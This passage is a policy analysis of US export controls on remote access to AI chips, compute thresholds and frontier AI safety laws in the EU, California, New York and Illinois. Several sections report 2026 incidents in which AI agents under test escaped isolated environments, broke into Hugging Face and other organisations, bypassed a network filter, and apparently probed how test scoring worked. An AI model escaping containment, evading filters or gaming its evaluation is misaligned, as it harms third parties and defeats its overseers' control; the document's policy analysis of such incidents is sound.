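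This mattered little until the United States began to restrict AI chips. The Bureau's October 2023 rule applied to chips sent "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but left unclear whether that included chips owned by a Malaysian company and rented by a Chinese one. Many companies assumed it did not. In May 2025 the Bureau told suppliers to be wary of data centres that trained models for Chinese companies, because the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (Mondaq, 2025) describes this as a "red flag", which obliges a supplier to ask questions but does not prohibit the sale. By 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, was calling cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy the chips.

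A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, as Latham & Watkins explain in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The House passed it on 12 January 2026. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored a Senate version, but the bill had not become law when the Bureau issued its own rule in November. A new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and the sponsors will have to start again if the bill has not passed by then.

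### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, meaning that companies must obey it while the Bureau collects comments, which it will do until mid-January 2027. The central provision requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries.

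A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (Katten, 2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company cannot escape the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau will review applications case by case.

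The 12 million TPP limit applies to the combined ratings of all the chips these companies can access. An operator has to count access across "linked data centers", which the rule defines as sites whose physical or digital connections let them share work and act as one, so it cannot avoid the limit by dividing one customer's chips among connected buildings. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that the text leaves unclear whether an operator must add separate customers together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one site, each has only 1.6 million TPP, and the operator needs a licence only if their combined total of nearly 16 million counts.

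The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Norway buys chips for European customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the Bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, although they have not moved. The operator then needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Suppliers must warn buyers of this in writing. The licence requirement also applies to chips in foreign-made servers, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

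The rule also covers indirect access. A data centre may be serving a restricted company if its customer, say a French AI developer, trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in that training or provides the company with models. This is the most ambitious provision, since the data centre's operator has no contract with the Chinese company and may never have heard of it.

#### Customer checks and contract clauses

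A chip seller must find out how the data centre buying its chips screens its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, and be able to show this to the Bureau. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the Bureau presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Export law already counts awareness that something is highly probable as "knowledge", so ignorance was never a complete defence. The new presumption gives a seller that cannot get an answer good reason not to sell.

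The rule gives companies strong reasons to rewrite their cloud contracts, though it does not prescribe the terms. Katten advise operators to make customers declare what they will use the chips for, forbid resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit, suspend or terminate. Operators would also track each customer group's total against the 12 million TPP threshold. Lenders would check compliance before financing data centres. This is close to Egan and Heim's scheme, except that the provider screens customers by nationality and has no duty to report on the safety of their models.

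#### The transition and the exemption

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. The Bureau does not define "significant volume", though it presumably means the 12 million TPP. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that it is also unclear what happens to a data centre that applies promptly and is still waiting in February. The main threat is that the operator will be unable to buy more chips, which is serious for a company that needs each new generation to keep its customers. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

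The data centre control has one exemption, for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a feed. Systems that generate text, images, software or other content do not qualify. A Chinese video company could keep its recommendations running on rented Nvidia chips, but it would need a licence to train a chatbot on the same cluster. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), anyone using the exemption must tell the Bureau which restricted company is the customer, how much computing power it gets and what checks have been done. Katten found that the rule's introduction appears to contradict the exemption by requiring operators serving recommender systems to obtain a licence after 90 days.

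### What 12 million TPP can train

One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed a total of 12 million. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) calculates that five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each with 72 Blackwell chips, would also exceed that total. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice that amount each year without a licence.

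Since TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, dividing it by 16 gives the speed at 16 bits:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

At 40 per cent utilisation that becomes 3 × 10¹⁷. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 13 months.

Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Training it on 758 H100s would take more than two years. The run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier example, which 20,000 H100s could finish in 90 days, would take six and a half years. No company could finish training a 2026 frontier model at this rate before the model fell behind the frontier. If the rule works as written, an operator would need a licence to rent a restricted company enough compute for frontier training from any one foreign data centre or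 linked group of them.

Smaller projects remain possible. Training at 8 bits can roughly double the speed. DeepSeek did much of its training at 8 bits and reported using 2.8 million H800 chip-hours for its 2024 model V3, one of the strongest open models of its time. At that rate, 758 chips would need about five months to train a similar model. A company could also use the chips to adapt an existing model or to run one for many users.

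The limit applies to capacity at any one time, regardless of how long the customer keeps it. A Chinese company that rents 3,000 H100s for a week exceeds the limit, though it can perform only about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. One that rents 750 for 13 months stays within the limit and can perform about fourteen times as much. Sellers can apply a capacity limit more easily because they can compare the number of chips in a contract with a fixed figure in advance. But if the aim is to prevent training above a certain size, the operator's metering records would be a better guide, and the rule makes little use of them.

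### Countries, chip factories and designers

The November rule also requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The Bureau considers these countries more likely than most to pass chips on to restricted buyers. Including those covered by earlier rules, about 45 countries are now subject to this requirement, according to Legal 500. Most applications to export to the United Arab Emirates, however, carry a presumption of approval, and no licence is needed when every recipient has been approved in advance.

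American companies can still send chips to their own data centres in the five countries without this licence. The exporter must report each month who received the chips, who owns the recipient, where the chips went, and their model, quantity and TPP, which gives officials a record of shipments to places where they suspect diversion. The exemption favours American cloud companies such as Microsoft over a Malaysian competitor, which has to apply for a licence and wait. Both companies remain subject to the 12 million TPP limit if they rent to Chinese customers.

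The Bureau says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States or adding licence requirements. Host governments may also collect information themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

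The rule also covers chip factories and the companies that package chips. A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent Nvidia chips might design its own and have a foreign factory make them, as Huawei did with the dies it obtained from TSMC. Factories already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip unless they had evidence to the contrary, such as a statement from a trusted factory or packager about the finished chip's characteristics. The Bureau no longer accepts such statements for chips from designers from China, other countries of concern and the five newly controlled countries. Those designers generally need "approved" or "authorized" status instead.

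A factory also needs a licence to send a controlled AI chip anywhere if the chip's designer is neither "authorized" nor "approved". Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), expect immediate disruption for some companies in friendly countries. Designers based in Israel, for example, cannot become "authorized", so the factories making their chips will need a licence unless the designers are already "approved".

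The Bureau formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. It kept the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, without which it could not apply its controls to a data centre in Norway.

### Doubts about the rule's legal basis

The Bureau had previously advised companies that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the Bureau can now impose every part of the rule without new legislation, particularly since the Bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The Bureau responds that it is regulating the chip, not the service. It argues that a chip is transferred when it starts working for a Chinese customer, and that Congress has already given the Bureau power over transfers. This argument is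 easier to accept when an operator is buying new chips than when it changes customers on chips it has owned for years.

The Bureau also claims that the October 2023 rule already covered some renting. In its view, sending chips to a data centre was an export "for" a Chinese company if that company used more than half of the data centre's compute. It encourages companies that sent chips to such data centres without a licence to report themselves. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls the Bureau's statements about past arrangements "significant but contestable".

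On this interpretation there are two separate tests. A data centre with 600 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company, passes the new test because it is below 12 million TPP, but fails the older one because the customer uses more than half of its capacity. A data centre that rents 1,000 of its 10,000 H100s to one Chinese company passes the older test but fails the new one. Together, the tests would stop an operator from building many small, unconnected sites, each for a single Chinese customer.

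Neither test applies to chips in the United States. As National Law Review points out, those chips have not been exported, so the new control does not cover a Chinese company that rents them from an American data centre. Other restrictions, such as those on military intelligence uses, still apply. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau authority over much of this renting, and officials would have learned of it through the customer checks proposed in January 2024. Without either measure, the rule is stricter on a Chinese company renting chips in Norway than on the same company renting them in Virginia.

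### What companies disclose about compute contracts

Some information about who rents compute is already public. OpenAI and Anthropic announce large deals, and publicly traded cloud companies must tell investors about commitments that affect their finances. The main commitments disclosed in 2025 are listed below. The Oracle figure comes from a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, and the others come from the companies.

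| Developer | Provider | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services |
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion over roughly five years |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion over seven years |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion in three contracts |
| Anthropic | Google | Up to one million of Google's own AI chips, with over a gigawatt due in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion of cloud services |
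| Anthropic | Amazon | More than a million Trainium2 chips, Amazon's own design, expected by the end of 2025 |

The table mixes dollars, chips and gigawatts, so adding up its entries requires assumptions. For example, if an H100 costs $2 to $3 an hour to rent (an assumed price), Amazon's $38 billion contract with OpenAI would pay for about 200,000 to 310,000 of them running continuously for seven years. That agrees with Amazon's statement that the deal covered hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, and the chips' combined TPP would be hundreds of times the 12 million limit. Outsiders can therefore estimate the scale of a contract, but they cannot learn from it how many chips are training a new model in a given month, or where.

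Securities filings are more reliable than announcements, but they are written for investors. In June 2025 Oracle told investors that it had signed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year but did not name the customer, which journalists later identified as OpenAI. CoreWeave disclosed in its prospectus that 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue came from Microsoft, because investors would want to know about such dependence. In January 2026 Microsoft reported that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of the $625 billion of business that its commercial customers had contracted for but not yet fully paid for.

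These filings show that companies disclose the existence and size of compute contracts when investors have a right to know. This weakens the objection that such information is too sensitive for compulsory reporting. A government that wanted to monitor training would still need details that investors do not ask for, such as how many chips are in use, where and when.

### What a provider cannot see, and what it may not want to stop

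A cloud company can measure how much a customer uses its services without knowing what the customer uses them for. In August 2025, *The Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The report prompted Microsoft to investigate, and by the following month it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft said it had examined its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content.

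Advocates can answer that oversight of frontier training depends more on the quantity of computing than on its purpose. A provider can report that someone is using 20,000 chips to train a model without knowing what the model is for, and officials can then question the developer. This argument fails for small but dangerous models, whose training would look like ordinary business. It also fails where a rule depends on purpose, because the provider must then rely on what its customer says. The November rule exempts recommender systems, for example, and its application can depend on whether a French developer is training a model for a Chinese client.

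Each provider also sees only its own share of a customer's rentals. A restricted company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without exceeding the limit at any of them. The sites might count as linked if the company connected them for one training run, but none of the operators would necessarily know about the other nine. Banks face the same problem with customers who split a large deposit into small ones, and regulators deal with it partly by collecting reports from many banks in one place. The November rule has no equivalent for rentals below the limit.

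Customers may also object on privacy grounds. They keep trade secrets and personal records in the cloud, and a foreign company may not want an American supplier to pass details of its owners and projects to the US government. American law already restricts what many cloud companies may voluntarily tell the government about their customers. Egan and Heim's threshold addresses much of this objection, since a hospital or a small software company would never approach it, and a count of chip-hours contains no patient records or source code. The threshold does less to address privacy objections to the checks on indirect access. A developer that rents thousands of chips may have to tell its cloud provider which companies buy its models, and that provider may be selling a competing model.

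Cloud providers also have a financial reason not to enforce the rules. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A company with $250 billion of future sales to one customer will be reluctant to cut that customer off. Banks have a similar conflict of interest, and the law deals with it by punishing them. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to failures in its money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Cloud checks would need penalties on that scale. Officials would probably also need the power to order a suspension themselves, so that the decision did not rest with the company that would lose the revenue.

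A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to check it. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own buildings, and xAI built its Colossus cluster in Memphis for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, but in November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres built to its own requirements. If know-your-customer checks made renting more burdensome, they would give large developers another reason to build. Governments can close this gap by requiring the owner of any sufficiently large cluster to report on it, whether or not the owner rents it out, as the Bureau proposed in September 2024. Google and xAI would then report directly to the government, with no independent provider to confirm their figures.

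## The case for safety regulation of developers

Advocates of safety regulation want the law to apply to developers because they decide what to train a model for, which tests to run, who may use the model and how closely to monitor it. A chip licence determines who may own computing power, and a cloud contract records how much of it a customer uses, but both still leave these decisions to the developer. A legislature can require the developer to check whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, guard the weights against theft, report accidents and admit an auditor. The Bureau of Industry and Security could write some of these duties into an export licence, but OpenAI doesn't need an export licence to install chips in a data centre in Texas.

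The advocates' best examples come from 2026. In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could exploit software flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the agents found an unknown flaw in a server connected to their supposedly isolated test environment, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations. A testing partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In September an OpenAI agent that was still in training bypassed a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to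 the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Nothing in these accounts suggests that either company lacked permission for its chips or had misled a cloud provider. Export controls and customer checks would not have prevented the break-ins, but a rule on how to isolate a test might have.

### Four laws

The EU and three American states have passed laws aimed at such developers. The EU's AI Act places two levels of duty on providers of general-purpose models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises these duties from the European Commission's guidance. Every provider must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If the model carries "systemic risk",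 which in practice means it is at or near the frontier, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these heavier duties.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it identifies and limits catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. The developer chooses its own danger levels and safeguards, and the state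 cannot require stricter ones, though it can punish a developer that breaks its commitments. The developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, and signed the final version in March 2026. The final version kept one important difference, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules under the act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York can therefore add detail without passing another law.

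Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require an annual independent audit of large developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or be paid a fee that depends on the findings. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, but the developer may show them only at its own offices and restrict note-taking. The audit covers compliance with the law's section on frameworks, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could still receive a clean report.

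The Illinois details in the table come from the text of the bill before the governor signed it.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | As in California | As in California |
| Compute threshold | About 10²³ FLOP for basic duties, 10²⁵ for systemic risk | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
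| Revenue threshold | None | Above $500 million a year for a "large" developer | As in California | As in California |
| What the public gets | Summary of training material | Safety framework, report on each new model | Safety framework, report on each new model | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| What officials get | Documentation on request, serious incidents | Incidents within 15 days, summaries of risks from in-house use | Incidents within 72 hours | Incidents within 72 hours, summaries of risks from in-house use, names of major owners |
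| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office, which can test models itself | Office of Emergency Services, Attorney General | Department of Financial Services, Attorney General | Independent auditor, state emergency agency, Attorney General |
| Highest penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, perhaps $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
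| From when | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

Accounts of New York's maximum penalty differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts it at $1 million per violation, while the governor's office announced in December 2025 that repeat violations could cost $3 million. Both figures are much smaller than the EU's. A company with $20 billion in annual sales could owe the EU $600 million, but at most $1 million to any of the three states for a first violation.

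In California and Illinois, smaller frontier developers, those with revenue of $500 million or less, must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. But the clauses that set civil penalties for failing to do so name only large developers.

### How a compute threshold works

All four laws use training compute to decide which models are covered. A developer can estimate it before training begins:

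training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments or other pieces of data it learns from. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backward to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations. The total is about 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter for every token.

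For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta's Llama 3.1, published in 2024, is almost exactly this size. Such a model is far above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but at only 36 per cent of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Its developer would have the EU's heavier duties and none of the US state duties for frontier models. The developer would need nearly 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters. The cluster of 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass the EU's threshold after about 15 days and the American one after about 146 days.

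Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters should be counted in the formula. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model well above the threshold.

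The formula also omits computation done after the main training run, but the California and Illinois laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the total. A developer that keeps improving a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore cross the threshold long after the first release.

Crossing a compute threshold has different legal effects in Europe and America. Under the Commission's guidelines, 10²³ FLOP is a sign that a model is general-purpose if it can also generate language, images or video. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that a model below that figure can still qualify and one above it can fall outside. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) describes 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial way of capturing the most advanced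 models. A provider may argue that its model is not one of them, and the Commission can add a smaller model that is. In the American state laws, 10²⁶ is part of the definition, so officials have no such discretion.

A fixed compute threshold is easy to apply but soon becomes outdated. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold could also miss dangerous models if developers learn to do more with less compute. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer could know before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify that. Authorities now depend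 largely on the developer's own compute figure. A cloud provider's invoice would set an upper limit on that figure, but the state laws do not require one.

### Thresholds on the model and on the company

A compute threshold applies to one model at a time. The states combine it with a revenue threshold to spare small companies the cost of writing frameworks and hiring auditors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's legislature first combined it with a cost threshold instead, requiring more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs for a single model. Until prices fell further, the cost threshold would have excluded almost no model that met the compute threshold. At the rental price of $2 to $3 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, and 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140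 million to $210 million.

Regulators have good reason to look at the company as a whole. Its network security protects every model it stores, and the same staff may set up the test environments for all of them. The break-in at Hugging Face came from a failure to isolate a test, which the amount of training compute would not have predicted. A company could also own ten models, each trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and remain outside all three state laws.

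Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up can spend several billion dollars of investors' money on training before it sells anything. If it trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the state laws would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a safety framework or an audit. A threshold based on spending on research and compute would cover such a company sooner than one based on revenue. Officials could check spending against invoices and tax records, though a company might try to divide it among subsidiaries. The state laws already prevent this for revenue by counting affiliated companies together.

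### Reaching a foreign developer

The EU has power over foreign developers because it controls access to its market. A provider based outside the EU has duties if it places a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model, and it must appoint a representative in the EU. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients of the Commission's first information requests.

The American state laws are less explicit about where they apply. Crowell & Moring read them as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which would include every major frontier developer worldwide. Illinois bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in the state without filing an annual disclosure statement, though the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day. California's definition of a frontier developer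 doesn't mention location, so a court would have to decide how far the state's authority extends.

The AI Act applies to a developer that trains on rented chips in Norway and sells in Paris, and no official has to trace the chips. But the law's penalties deter a developer only to the extent that it wants to keep selling. OpenAI has offices and paying customers in California and Europe, so regulators there have leverage over it. A Chinese developer that gives its weights away may have no revenue in Illinois, and the state's attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from it.

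### Models in training or used in-house

A law that regulates products on the market has trouble covering models that have not been released. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes the same exclusion in the article on the law's scope. The AI Act does apply in part during training, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. But a company could use a powerful model in its own laboratory for months without putting it on the market.

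For this reason, lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the summer's break-ins (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). A Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording, because breaking into a company's servers is not the same as being offered for sale.

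The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks arising from development as well as use. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such models in Europe. If a tested model was already on the market, or was a modified version of one that was, the Commission could treat poor isolation as a failure to manage the model's risks. The argument is weaker for an entirely new, unreleased model.

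California's law covers more of what developers do internally. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run intended to use more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer's framework must cover in-house use of its models, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. The company must also normally send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months. Illinois has copied these provisions.

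California's duty to report incidents is much narrower. Officials must hear of a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

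No deaths or injuries followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion. Only the fourth definition might apply, and OpenAI could argue that finding a flaw in a server is not deception. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to tell California about one of the most serious AI incidents of the year. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that New York uses much the same definition. Illinois does too. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is broader and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

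Even a broad reporting duty depends on the company noticing what its models have done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic discovered its three cases by searching old records after OpenAI's became public. The American deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that keeps poor records can report late without breaking the law. Rules on monitoring would therefore help more than shorter deadlines.

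### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and used them within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training material nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August.

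The Commission turned to the break-ins in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Officials wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November.

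On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company or found that either broke the law.

If the replies leave questions open, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a model's risks. In extreme cases it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September, as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A recall could not reach weights that people had already downloaded. It would also strain relations with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology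 laws to target American firms.

Enforcement does not yet cover models released before August 2025, which companies have until August 2027 to bring into compliance. In America, New York and Illinois have nothing to enforce before January 2027. California's first public summary of incident reports, which will be anonymized, is due the same month.

### Voluntary commitments

Some companies have offered more than the law requires. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

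An evaluator who is present during tests could notice an escape that an annual auditor would read about months later. Outsiders can also learn a lot when a company gives them access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked, whereas Hardwareluxx describes them as looking for the answers. But a company can withdraw its invitation to an evaluator and, unless a law or contract provides otherwise, limit what the evaluator sees and tells the government.

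On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee it, and in early October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

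The companies that signed the accord made it harder to argue that outside audits are unworkable. The accord is still weaker than Illinois' law, which allows fines for large developers that refuse an audit. It is still unclear under either arrangement whether private auditors can do the work of public regulators.

### Attempts to override the states

The same White House has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws that conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast,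 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Neither measure is a statute, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois remain on the books.

Political pressure has been more effective against a bill that had not yet passed. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In February 2026 the White House told a leading Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Its author, Doug Fiefia, is also a Republican and plans to reintroduce it.

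Congress can override state laws but has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the three existing state laws.

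The three frontier laws place their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million and use nearly the same definitions, so technology companies' argument that they need one national rule is a weak objection to them. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, warned in a debate that conflicting state requirements weigh most on small businesses, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). That is a fair complaint about AI laws in general. CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three frontier laws together already amount to a national standard in practice. A developer can meet the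 incident deadlines in all three states by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 when lives are in immediate danger.

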